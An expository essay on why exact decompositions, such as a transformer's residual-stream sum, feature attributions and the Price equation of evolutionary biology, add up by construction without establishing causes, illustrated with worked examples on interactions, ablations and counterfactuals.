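# Exact decompositions in interpretability: when a sum explains a model's behaviour and when it only restates it

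## What an exact decomposition is and what it leaves open

An exact decomposition splits a quantity into parts that add up to it exactly. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do, use these decompositions to explain single outputs of models whose workings nobody can follow by eye. For example, they divide the score a model gave to a loan application, or to a candidate next word, among the model's inputs or its internal parts. One popular method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

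The terms of an exact decomposition add up to the model's output by construction, which does not establish that they cause it. The question of whether such terms are causes is older than modern neural networks. Evolutionary biologists have argued over it for decades in the case of the Price equation, an exact identity for the change in a population's average trait.

### Models, components and transformers

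Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. Each entry in the list is an input feature, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel. If a model has many outputs, we pick one to explain. A model component is any part of the computation between input and output that we can single out and alter.

The most studied components belong to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the earlier positions and brings over a weighted mix of their contents. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the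 vector at each position separately, with a nonlinear function in the middle. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives the logits, which are scores for the candidate next tokens, and a last step turns them into probabilities.

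Because everything gets added, the final vector is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out, and for a model with L layers it comes to

h(L) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(L) + MLP(L),

where h(0) is the starting vector and the other terms are what each layer's heads and MLP added. Real transformers also rescale the vector along the way, a step the survey leaves out of its notation. That aside, the architecture supplies an exact decomposition for free.

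### Completeness is cheap

An attribution is the share of an output that a method assigns to one input feature or component. Most methods divide up a difference: the model's output on the actual input, f(x), minus its output on a baseline, f(x′). The baseline is a reference input, or a distribution of inputs, such as a blank image or the average applicant. If φᵢ is the attribution to feature i, a method has completeness when

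φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard exact decomposition as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. Its appeal is that a rejected loan applicant, for example, can see how much each feature contributed to their score.

Any output equals any number, such as today's temperature in Oslo, plus the difference between the output and that number. This two-part decomposition is exact for every model on every day, even though the temperature is unrelated to the output. Such an equation is an identity, which means it holds by algebra whatever the facts are, so no observation could contradict it. Real attribution methods are far less arbitrary, since they get their terms by running the model or differentiating it. Their merit comes from how they get the terms, not from the fact that the terms add up.

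In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) made much the same complaint about a standard equation in genetics. The equation expresses an individual's deviation from the population average as the sum of a genetic part, an environmental part, an interaction and an error. Lewontin called it "completely tautological", because the interaction and the error are defined so that the two sides must balance. An equation that could be false would need a function linking the trait to something measured independently, such as temperature in degrees.

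A causal claim can be false because it predicts the result of an intervention, which means setting one variable by hand and letting everything downstream of it respond. For example, "raising x by 2 adds 4 to z" is wrong if z goes up by 7. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims into the three levels of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level contains claims about which things occur together, the second contains claims about what changes under an intervention, and the highest contains claims about what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention. Evidence from one level does not support a claim on a higher one. An identity by itself hardly belongs on the ladder, since it holds whatever the experimental results.

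### One product, several exact splits

For example, let z = b × x, where b is the price of a good in dollars, x is the number of units sold and z is the revenue. If the price rises from $2 to $3 and the number of units from 4 to 6, revenue rises by $10, from $8 to $18. How much of that rise is due to the price, and how much to the units?

The evolutionary biologist Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, starts from the product rule for finite differences:

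Δz = b·Δx + x′·Δb,

where Δ stands for a change and the prime marks a new value. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 to the units and 6 × 1 = 6 to the price. The algebra is just as happy with Δz = b′·Δx + x·Δb, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 to the units and 4 × 1 = 4 to the price. The only difference is the order of the changes: Frank's version moves the units while the price is still 2, and the other version moves the price before the units. Averaging over the two orders gives 5 and 5. So the price matters more than the units, or less, or the same, and all three sums are exact.

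Analysts face this choice when they explain a change in a business metric. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) compares two methods for doing so, and one of its examples is revenue, which is units sold times average price. One method averages over all orderings of the factors, as the Shapley value does, and the other uses an ordering fixed in advance.

Now do the experiments. Changing x alone takes revenue from 8 to 12 and so adds 4. Changing b alone also takes it to 12 and adds 4. The separate effects come to 8, and the missing 2 is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Here it is the extra dollar charged on each of the two extra units. Those 2 dollars exist only because both changes happened, and they belong to neither. The economist Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*,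 gives the general formula for two factors,

interaction = f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀,

in which the subscripts record whether each factor has its new value (1) or its old one (0). In the example that is 18 − 12 − 12 + 8 = 2. The same number measures how far the effect of one factor depends on the other: two more units add 4 dollars at the old price and 6 at the new.

Any exact split into two terms gives x its own 4 plus some portion of the interaction, which is 2, and gives b its own 4 plus the rest. The sum is exact whatever the portion, so the algebra doesn't determine how to divide the 2. Biewen recommends keeping the interaction as a third term, 4 + 4 + 2. That sum is also exact, and more informative, but it no longer divides the whole rise between the two factors.

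One can also experiment with ablation, an intervention that removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. The component's effect is the output without the ablation minus the output with it. If the final revenue is 18, putting x back to 4 lowers it by 6, and putting b back to 2 instead also lowers it by 6. The two effects now add up to 12, which counts the interaction twice because each ablation removes it. Setting either factor to zero removes all 18 dollars, so the two "contributions" total 36.

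| Procedure | Given to x | Given to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change x, then b | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Change b, then x | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Average of the two orders | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Change each alone, from the old values | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Undo each alone, from the new values | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Every 4 and every 6 in the table is the true result of some experiment. In Frank's split, 4 is what two more units add at the old price, and 6 is what the higher price adds once sales have gone up. Both numbers correctly answer what-if questions, but the questions start from different situations, and the label "due to x" leaves out the situation. No single experiment of this kind gives the 5, which is the average of two results.

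In real data, the interaction can account for most of a change, rather than 2 in 10. Biewen describes East Germany after reunification in 1990, when unemployment rose steeply and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Applying the later unemployment level to the 1990 income structure has almost no effect on the distribution of incomes, because the incomes of employed and unemployed people did not yet differ much. Applying it to the later structure has an extreme effect. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, split changes in the share of couples with equal schooling into an effect of people's preferences, an effect of who was available, and an interaction. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the preference effect was negative when the interaction was kept separate and positive when the interaction was added to it. For the United States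 and Portugal, the choice hardly mattered.

### When all the splits agree

If the quantity had been z = b + x, it would have risen from 6 to 9, with x accounting for 2 of the rise and b for 1, in either order, building up or taking away. Biewen shows that, for any number of factors, all orders give the same terms if and only if every interaction is zero, and that the terms then equal the effects of changing each factor alone. Lewontin illustrates the point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

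An exact sum can match the results of interventions if the system's components don't interact, but the absence of interaction has to be established separately. Lewontin warns that an interaction that looks small over a narrow range of conditions may be large over a wider one. There is little reason to expect interactions to be absent in transformers. Each attention head multiplies its attention weights by the contents it moves, and both depend on the input, so the b × x problem arises in every head.

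### When one factor drives the other

The experiments so far changed one factor and held the other fixed, but often the other would change too. A seller might always set the price at half the number of units ordered, so that b = x/2. Four orders still mean a price of 2 and six a price of 3, so every split in the table stays the same. But raising orders from 4 to 6 now raises the price as well, and revenue rises by the full 10. This is the total effect of x, the change in output when we change x and let the factors that depend on it respond. The direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through changes in those factors. Holding the price fixed gives a direct effect of 4 at a price of 2, and 6 at a price of 3.

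That dependence is general. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, notes that the direct effect in a linear system is the same wherever one holds the intermediate variable, while in a nonlinear system it usually varies with that value. Pearl's extreme case is a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whom the treatment helps only in combination with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but has one if aspirin is held at some positive dose.

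The recorded values of b, x and z, and therefore the sums, are the same whether or not the price follows the orders, but the effect of the extra orders is 10 in one case and 4 in the other. Removing the interaction would not help. If z = b + x and b = x/2, the exact split gives x a share of 2, while the total effect of x is 3.

When an early attention head in a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, every later layer computes from the altered stream. Ablating that head therefore removes its own term from the sum and also changes many later terms. The sum shows what each component added on a given run, but finding out what the others would have added without that head requires an experiment.

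### From terms to mechanisms

People who explain a model's output usually want to know its mechanism, meaning the parts of the system and the causal steps between them that produce the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) contrasts mechanisms, whose parts are organised and interact, with aggregates, whose properties are sums over their parts. A clock's weight is the sum of the weights of its pieces, but its timekeeping depends on how the pieces interact. An exact decomposition writes any output as a sum, even when interacting parts produced it.

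One successful intervention does not reveal a mechanism either. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chatbot's refusals. If altering the activity in some layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer matters to refusal under the conditions tested. It does not follow that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of prompt.

Several authors have tried to state what one must add to an exact sum before reading its terms as causes. For Frank, a decomposition becomes causal when one treats the coefficients as effects and chooses a what-if comparison that determines what to hold fixed. The 2012 version of Biewen's paper allows a causal reading if the counterfactual outcomes, such as the 12 dollars of revenue in the one-change experiments, are correctly specified. *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) requires conditions on a diagram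 of which variables influence which, because the statistical split works just as well when the variables are in an order that contradicts the causal one. All three add information that the sum does not contain, but they differ over what kind is needed, so the question remains open. For a neural network, at least, researchers can obtain much of this information by setting an internal value by hand and running the model again.

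## The Price equation and the charge that it is a tautology

The Price equation splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population from one generation to the next into a part for selection and a part for everything else. George Price published it in 1970 and extended it in 1972. Critics of the equation call it a tautology, and some of its defenders agree but don't see why that should count against it.

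### Deriving the equation

Suppose N parents reproduce asexually, so that every offspring has one parent. Parent i has a trait value zᵢ, which can be anything measurable, such as height or the number of copies of a gene. Its fitness wᵢ is its number of offspring. Its offspring have an average trait value of zᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is called the transmission bias. Let E stand for the average over all parents, z̄ for their average trait value and w̄ for their average fitness.

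Together the parents have Nw̄ offspring. To get the offspring's average trait, add up their traits parent by parent and divide by that number:

z̄′ = E(w(z + δ))/w̄ = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄.

Subtracting z̄ from both sides gives the change:

Δz̄ = (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄.

The expression in brackets is, by definition, the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. Dividing it by w̄ amounts to measuring each parent's fitness relative to the average, so

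Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E(wδ)/w̄.

Biologists usually read the first term as selection and the second as transmission, which covers every way in which offspring differ from their parents.

Take a population of two. Parent A has trait 1 and three offspring, which average 0.8. Parent B has trait 0 and one offspring, also at 0. The parents average 0.5 and the four offspring average 2.4/4 = 0.6, so the trait has gone up by 0.1. Average fitness is 2. The covariance of w and z is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and dividing by 2 gives 0.25. The average of wδ is (3 × −0.2 + 1 × 0)/2 = −0.3, and dividing by 2 gives −0.15. So

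0.1 = 0.25 − 0.15.

If the offspring had been exact copies of their parents, three quarters of them would have had a trait value of 1, and the average would have risen by 0.25. But the trait value of A's offspring is 0.2 lower than A's, and because they make up three quarters of the new generation, this reduces that rise by 0.15.

The derivation uses no facts about genes or environments. It doesn't even need the right family tree, since the assignment of descendants to ancestors can be arbitrary, as Frank pointed out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012). Suppose we swap the two broods by mistake, so that A gets the single offspring at 0 and B gets the three that average 0.8. The selection term becomes −0.25 and the transmission term 0.35, which still add up to 0.1, so checking the sum alone would not reveal the mistake.

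Price also wrote the covariance as Cov(w, z) = β × Var(z), where Var(z) is the variance of the trait and β is the slope of the straight line that best fits a plot of fitness against trait. In the example the variance is 0.25 and the slope is 2, because fitness goes from 1 to 3 as the trait goes from 0 to 1. Much of the dispute is about whether this slope can be read as the trait's effect, meaning that the trait gives its bearer two extra offspring.

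### The charge

In *SuperCooperators* (2011), Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call the Price equation "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". In a passage that Frank quotes at length, they warn that it "can fool people into believing that they have built a mathematical model". They write that it seems to produce answers but achieves nothing.

They cite the economist Matthijs van Veelen, who with three colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's quip that the secret of success is to score one goal more than your opponent. This is true of every win, but it doesn't help a coach work out how to win.

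Van Veelen has made this case since 2005, and looks back on it in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025). One early objection was that Price's covariance isn't strictly a covariance, because it is computed from a list of parents and offspring, while a covariance is a property of a random variable. Van Veelen admits that this seems nit-picking, but he thinks biologists adopted the vocabulary of regression without the worries that go with it in statistics, such as whether the model suits the data and whether the sample is large enough. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless, except in simple linear models.

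He also has a joke version. Let h be Planck's constant and DK the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest, and define γ as Cov(w, z)/(h × DK). Then

w̄Δz̄ = γ × h × DK + E(wδ)

for any population whatever. This equation is as exact and as general as Price's. It is also as uninformative as splitting a model's output into the temperature in Oslo and a remainder.

### Whole populations and luck

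Frank answers the complaint about covariance by noting that Price said in 1972 that he was describing whole populations, not samples. The covariance of a whole population is a fact about that population and does not have to be estimated.

Van Veelen replies that even complete records may not answer the interesting question. Suppose a study covers everyone born in the UK between 2000 and 2005 with some genetic disorder. If one person in a thousand has it, the records include a few thousand cases, and a doctor can learn a lot about the next patient's chances from the share who survived to adulthood. If one in a million has it, the records are just as complete, but they include only a handful of people and the doctor learns little.

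The same thing happens to Price's slope in a small model of his. One parent carries a gene and the other doesn't. The non-carrier has 0 or 2 offspring with equal chances, and the carrier has 1 or 3, so the gene adds one offspring on average. All offspring are copies of their parents, which makes the transmission term zero. Four outcomes are equally likely:

| Non-carrier's offspring | Carrier's offspring | Slope β | Change in the gene's frequency |
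|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1/2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | +1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | +1/10 |

The equation balances in every row, including one where the slope is −1 even though the gene helps its carrier on average. The four slopes average 1, which is the true effect, but a biologist sees only one row. Price's equation holds for any outcome, including one produced by luck.

### What the defenders value

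Frank accepts the word "tautology". He had used it himself in 1995, and is annoyed that the critics present it as their own discovery. He had also written that other methods can solve any problem the equation can solve.

He defends it by arguing that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different ways, some more revealing than others. In an example he borrows from the mathematician Barry Mazur, the number 1729 can also be written as 1 + 12³, or described as the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. All three refer to the same number, but the last states a property that is hard to see from the digits.

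Frank most wants to bring out an invariance in the Price equation. Two populations with the same covariance between relative fitness and trait undergo the same amount of selection, however much they differ otherwise. He concedes that this can sound like saying the outcome is the outcome, but it leads to further rewritings, one of which connects selection to information theory. In the two-parent population, relative fitness is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.25. Squaring the change in each parent's share of the population, dividing by the original share and adding the results also gives 0.25 (0.0625/0.5 + 0.0625/0.5). Apart from a scale factor, that sum is the Fisher information, a standard measure in statistics. Frank takes this as a hint that populations accumulate information as they evolve, though he says the implications remain to be explored.

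Gardner (2020) addresses the football comparison in *Price's equation made clear*. A child learning the game might ask how her team can win, and "by scoring more goals than the other team" is what she needs to hear. Gardner argues that the equation is useful in the same way. It predicts nothing, but it defines selection in full generality, which a model with particular assumptions cannot do. Some supposed essentials of selection then turn out to be optional. For example, Darwin drew on Malthus's idea of competition for scarce resources, but the covariance has no term for resources. Selection occurs even when every lineage is growing exponentially, provided that they grow at different rates.

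The best evidence that such a definition is useful comes from the study of altruism. Biologists long disagreed about why animals help others to their own detriment. According to the theory of kin selection, altruists benefit relatives, who tend to carry the same genes, while according to group selection, groups with more altruists do better than others. Gardner credits the Price equation with showing that these theories are two ways of splitting the same covariance.

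For example, a population of six might consist of a pair of altruists, a mixed pair, and a pair of non-altruists. Everyone starts with two offspring, and each altruist gives up one so that its partner can have three more. The paired altruists then have 4 each, the lone altruist has 1 and its partner 5, and the last two have 2 each. Altruists and non-altruists both average 3, so the covariance is zero and selection favours neither.

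The group account splits this zero into +1/3 between pairs, since pairs with more altruists do better, and −1/3 within pairs, since the altruist in a mixed pair does worse than its partner. The kin account uses Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964. Under this rule, altruism spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the altruist, b the benefit to the partner and r their relatedness. Here c is 1 and b is 3. Two thirds of the altruists have an altruist partner, compared with one third of the non-altruists, and r is the difference, 1/3. So rb equals c, and the share of altruists again stays the same.

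Gardner concludes that a fierce debate was largely over nothing, but not everyone agrees. The paper by van Veelen and colleagues with the Cruyff quip is titled *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, where inclusive fitness is the kin account.

### Unification without explanation

Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The Mirror of Physics*, think that a fundamental law ought to be nearly empty. Newton's second law alone does little more than define force. Its content comes from special laws for gravity, springs and so on, but generations of physicists used the second law itself as a guide to what to look for. They see the Price equation the same way. It has two terms for the causes of evolutionary change, which biologists fill in with models of particular processes. With added assumptions, it yields several older results, such as the breeder's equation for predicting how a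 herd responds to selection.

In 2008, Coulson and Tuljapurkar derived a version of the Price equation for populations with overlapping generations and applied it to red deer. Selection on survival acted strongly as the deer aged, but the average trait stayed the same because differences between parents and offspring cancelled the effect of selection. The decomposition was clearly useful here, because a biologist who looked only at the average would have concluded that nothing was happening.

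Luque and Baravalle also acknowledge that the covariance in the general equation measures only an association, so the trait need not cause the difference in fitness. In their scheme, natural selection has the same formula as genetic drift, which is change by chance. The only difference is that selection requires the trait to affect fitness, a condition added from outside the equation.

The covariance by itself counts luck as well as selection, which is a problem for the claim that it defines selection. Gardner's remedy is to replace each parent's actual number of offspring with its expected number. In the four-outcome model, the expected numbers are 1 and 2, which gives the correct slope of 1. But expected numbers come from a model of how reproduction works, not from a record of births, so the improved definition needs information that the identity doesn't supply.

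Luque and Baravalle have since adopted a more modest comparison. *The Value of Price* (Baravalle, Roffé and colleagues, 2024) argues that the equation is "not explanatory in itself" and likens it to Galileo's kinematics, which describes how bodies move but leaves out the forces. The equation still unifies evolutionary biology by giving its different branches a common statement of what they have to explain. An earlier talk, *Kinematic and dynamical aspects of the Price equation*, attributes many of the disagreements to people mistaking Price's description for an explanation.

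### One identity for every model

Van Veelen's 2025 paper is more constructive than the earlier ones. Price's slope comes from fitting a straight line to fitness. But one can just as well fit a curve,

w = α + β₁z + β₂z² + … + error,

and choose the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Because the curve has a constant α, the errors then add up to zero. Because it has a linear term, they also add up to zero after one multiplies each by its parent's z. It follows that the errors have no covariance with the trait, and so the fitted fitnesses have exactly the same covariance with it as the real ones. Putting the fitted values into Price's equation gives

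w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(z, z²) + … + E(wδ).

With only the linear term, this is the original Price equation. Adding a squared term gives a second equation, and adding a cubed term gives a third. The model can also include other variables, such as a partner's trait. Every statistical model with a constant and a linear term gives one such identity.

Van Veelen then simulated what happens when the equation doesn't match the facts. The trait z was a gene dose, with 2,500 parents at each of the eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and offspring were copies of their parents. A parent's expected number of offspring was 1 + z in one population and 1 + z² in the other. In the second population, the true linear coefficient was therefore 0 and the true quadratic coefficient was 1.

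| Expected offspring | Version of the equation | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + z | linear | 0.983 | none |
| 1 + z | quadratic | 0.999 | −0.016 |
| 1 + z² | linear | 0.984 | none |
| 1 + z² | quadratic | 0.040 | 0.944 |

In the second population, the change in the average dose, multiplied by average fitness, was 0.0984364. Both Var(z) and Cov(z, z²) are 0.1. The linear version gives 0.984364 × 0.1 and the quadratic version gives 0.040494 × 0.1 + 0.943870 × 0.1, both of which are exactly right. But the linear version has a linear coefficient of 0.984 where the true one is 0, while both coefficients in the quadratic version are close to their true values. Including an unnecessary term does little harm, as the second row shows, but leaving out a term that matters can be very misleading.

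The gene works differently in the populations in the first and third rows, but the original Price equation gives practically the same slope for both. A biologist therefore can't tell from the slope which of the two populations it came from.

The figure of 0.984 still seems to have some meaning. In both populations, a parent with dose 1 can expect one more offspring than a parent with dose 0, and 0.984 is a fair average of the gene's effect across an evenly spread population. In the second population, though, a small increase in dose has almost no effect for a parent near 0 and about twice the average effect for a parent near 1. The slope therefore describes this mix of parents and may not hold for another.

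### Coefficients that move

Van Veelen proposes to use shifting coefficients as a warning sign. A correct model's coefficients stay the same when the make-up of the population changes, so if they shift, the model has left something out.

Suppose fitness is 2z², with no randomness, so that doses of 0, ½ and 1 give fitnesses of 0, ½ and 2. Price's slope is 1 in a population that contains only the doses 0 and ½, and 3 in one that contains only ½ and 1, even though the gene works the same way in both. The quadratic version recovers the true coefficients, 0 for z and 2 for z², from any mix of all three doses.

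A shifting slope can even change sign, as it does for some genes that are best in a single copy. With coefficients of 1 for z and −1 for z², and doses of 0, ½ and 1 for zero, one and two copies, such a gene spreads in a randomly mating population while its frequency is below one half and declines above that. The quadratic version describes this with two constants. The linear version has a single slope, equal to ½ minus the frequency, so the gene appears beneficial when it is rare and harmful when it is common.

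The six altruists and non-altruists give a similar result. Regressing fitness on an individual's own trait alone, ignoring the partner, gives a slope of 0, as if altruism had no cost. In a large population with random pairs, relatedness is 0 and the slope is −1. The actual cost is one offspring in both cases. Biologists avoid this error by using Hamilton's rule, which includes the partner. But the rule is open to the same criticism when the contributions of two altruists interact, because the estimated cost and benefit then change with the population unless the regression includes an interaction term, as David Queller's did in 1985.

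All of these rules, even the one that ignores partners, correctly predict whether altruism will spread, because they all come from identities. So the fact that Hamilton's rule always gets the direction right, which its defenders have often cited, is no reason to prefer it to the others. Field studies also cannot test the rule if costs and benefits are defined by regression, because no data could violate it. In his published reply to reviewers, van Veelen says that all 12 studies in a 2014 review of tests of Hamilton's rule were based on the mistaken idea that it could fail. He wants biologists to ask which version of the rule applies to which behaviour.

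"Dynamic insufficiency" means that one can't simply run the Price equation forward, because doing so requires the covariance in the next generation, which the equation doesn't provide. Frank and van Veelen agree that this depends on the assumptions one adds and isn't a flaw in the equation. Many biologists use the same term for shifting coefficients, but van Veelen treats those as a separate problem. With fitness 2z² and exact copying, one can calculate every future generation, and the slope still shifts.

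The reviewers largely accepted the argument. One noted that the idea of extra terms wasn't entirely new, and objected to the name "generalized Price equation" because the covariance is the same number whichever model one fits. Van Veelen conceded this for the covariance form but kept the name, because the form with coefficients generalises Price's. Another reviewer doubted that field biologists could estimate so many coefficients, since they rarely estimate even the three quantities in the standard rule.

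### Where this leaves the dispute

Nobody disputes the equation's algebra. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (2020), call the equation "beyond reproach" as abstract mathematics. Bourrat and colleagues (2023) point out that authors on both sides of the debate have long agreed that it can't predict anything by itself. They also note that similar camps have formed in ecology, where researchers use the equation to compare ecosystems.

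Gardner's main claim is consistent with the simulation. Every version of the equation gives the same total for selection, and Gardner is right that the slope times the variance equals that total however badly the line fits. But the simulation refutes the further inference that the slope is the effect of the gene. Biologists make that inference whenever they call regression coefficients costs and benefits without checking that the model fits.

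The defenders have a good case that the equation helps researchers organise a field and notice forces that cancel out, as in the red deer. That answers the complaint that it is as useless as Cruyff's quip. But being useful doesn't make the equation's terms causes, and Baravalle and colleagues no longer claim that the equation explains anything.

Van Veelen's remedy of checking the fit is also limited. It guards against fitting the wrong curve, but a gene that has no effect on fitness and always travels with a helpful one will still have a steady slope and pass every test of fit. Telling the two apart requires asking how fitness would change if only one of the genes were different. Frank builds this kind of comparison into his later chain-rule argument.

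## What turns a term of the Price equation into a cause

In the two-parent population, the Price equation splits a rise of 0.1 into +0.25 for selection and −0.15 for transmission. Biologists usually interpret such numbers as the contributions of two processes. The philosophers Samir Okasha and Jun Otsuka examine that interpretation in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* by working out what would have happened without each process.

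### Removing one process at a time

They compare Price's equation with a rival that is just as exact:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z′) + δ̄.

Here z′ is the average trait of a parent's offspring, and δ̄ is the average transmission bias when every parent counts equally, however many offspring it has. In the example, z′ is 0.8 for A and 0 for B, which gives

0.1 = 0.20 − 0.10.

Biologists disagree about which of the two splits isolates selection, and they have defended each by pointing to which variables appear in its terms. Price's split has fitness in both terms, so a change in selection would alter both. The rival split has fitness only in the covariance, but that covariance also contains the offspring's traits, and with them the transmission bias. Okasha and Otsuka doubt that anyone can tell what a term means causally from its symbols, so they turn to counterfactuals.

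Suppose A's offspring had been exact copies of A. The new generation would have averaged 0.75, a rise of 0.25 instead of 0.1, so transmission bias made a difference of −0.15. Suppose instead that there had been no selection. The smallest change that removes it is to give each parent two offspring, keeping the total at four and the offspring's traits as they were. The new generation would have averaged 0.4, a fall of 0.1, so selection made a difference of +0.20.

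| Change in the average trait | Offspring copy their parents | Offspring as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Two offspring each | 0 | −0.10 |
| Three for A, one for B | +0.25 | +0.10 |

Price's equation therefore has the right number for transmission and the rival has the right number for selection. But 0.20 − 0.15 is 0.05, and the trait rose by 0.10. The reason is an interaction. Selection raises the share of A's offspring from a half to three quarters, and the members of that extra quarter fall short of A by 0.2, which lowers the average by 0.05. A three-part version of the equation shows this separately:

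Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + Cov(w/w̄, δ) + δ̄ = 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.10.

The difference made by selection is 0.25 − 0.05, and the difference made by transmission is −0.05 − 0.10. Both include the −0.05, just as undoing the price rise and undoing the extra sales each removed the same 2 dollars of revenue.

The interaction should be close to zero in a large population if every parent has offspring and offspring differ from their parents only because of mutation and chance. But some genes get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm, and these genes often harm the animals that carry them. Transmission bias is then correlated with fitness, and the interaction can be substantial.

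### What the thought experiments assume

If we give A two offspring instead of three and leave their traits unchanged, we assume that brood size doesn't affect those traits. Suppose the trait is body size, and A's offspring were small because three of them had to share the food. If two would have averaged 0.9, the new generation would have averaged 0.45 without selection, so selection made a difference of 0.15 rather than 0.20. The records of parents and offspring are the same whether or not brood size affects body size.

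Some authors speak of selection only if the trait causes the difference in fitness, while others count any covariance between trait and fitness as selection. Okasha and Otsuka find it striking that even under the looser definition, one needs a causal assumption to say how much of the change was due to selection.

A further difficulty is that the rival equation needs a transmission bias even for parents without offspring. If a third parent, C, has trait 1 and no offspring, the average falls from 0.667 among the parents to 0.6 among the offspring. Price assigned childless parents a bias of zero. This choice doesn't affect his own equation, which multiplies the bias by fitness, and C's fitness is zero. In the rival equation, it gives a transmission term of −0.067 and a selection term of zero. If we instead assume that C's offspring would have fallen short by 0.2, as A's did, the transmission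 term is −0.133 and the selection term is +0.067. Whether selection made any difference therefore depends on what we assume about offspring that never existed. Okasha and Otsuka think the hypothetical value is the right one for causal purposes, though nobody can observe it.

### A group term without a group cause

The equation's split into selection between groups and selection within them raises the more familiar problem of correlation without causation. Okasha and Otsuka borrow an example from the biologist George Williams. If fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones, a herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer, even if belonging to a fast herd doesn't help any of the deer.

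Suppose six deer live in three pairs, one with two fast deer, one with a fast and a slow deer, and one with two slow deer. A fast deer has four offspring and a slow one has two, whatever its partner is like. The pairs average 4, 3 and 2 offspring per deer, the same as the three pairs of altruists and non-altruists, so the covariance between pairs is again +1/3. But an individual's success depended on its partner in the altruism example and doesn't among the deer, so the between-pair term here is a by-product of how the fast deer are distributed among the pairs.

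Okasha and Otsuka advise against defining group selection as any covariance between groups. Both cases would then qualify, and biologists would lose the distinction between a trait that evolved because it helps groups and one that merely happens to help them. The between-group term can also be zero when there is a real group effect, because an individual effect can cancel it.

### Two causal graphs

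A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In the graph that Okasha and Otsuka take as their standard case, one arrow runs from the parent's trait to the parent's fitness and another from the parent's trait to the offspring's trait. Both thought experiments make sense under this graph because no arrow runs between fitness and the offspring's trait in either direction. One can equalise fitness without changing the offspring's trait, and remove the transmission bias without changing fitness.

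The other graph describes a gene that makes its carriers more fertile but also leads them to wander into a region with high radiation. The radiation kills some carriers and causes mutations in the offspring of others. Because this behaviour affects both fitness and transmission, the terms of the equation no longer correspond to separate mechanisms. Keeping the animals away from the radiation would change all the terms at once, although the equation would still hold.

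With the standard graph, and if nothing else links a parent's fitness to its offspring's trait, the equation takes a form that breeders know:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) × h + δ̄.

Here h is the heritability, the slope of the line that best predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's. In the two-parent population it is 0.8, and the equation gives 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.10. Each of these three numbers can be changed without changing the others. If both parents had the same number of offspring, the 0.25 would become zero. If each parent's offspring averaged 0.4, the heritability would become zero. If all the offspring were larger by 0.1, the −0.10 would become zero. By this test the three numbers reflect distinct causal processes. But 0.25 and 0.8 are multiplied together, so they don't have separate shares of the rise, and it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

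Okasha and Otsuka compare the usual reading of the Price equation to sorting the cash in a purse into coins and notes. But when biologists attribute change to selection, they are asking a causal question, more like where the money came from. To answer it, they have to imagine a case in which one source is missing and work out what would happen. They can only do this if the causal structure stays the same between the real case and the imagined one. The Price equation leaves out this structure, which the causal graph represents.

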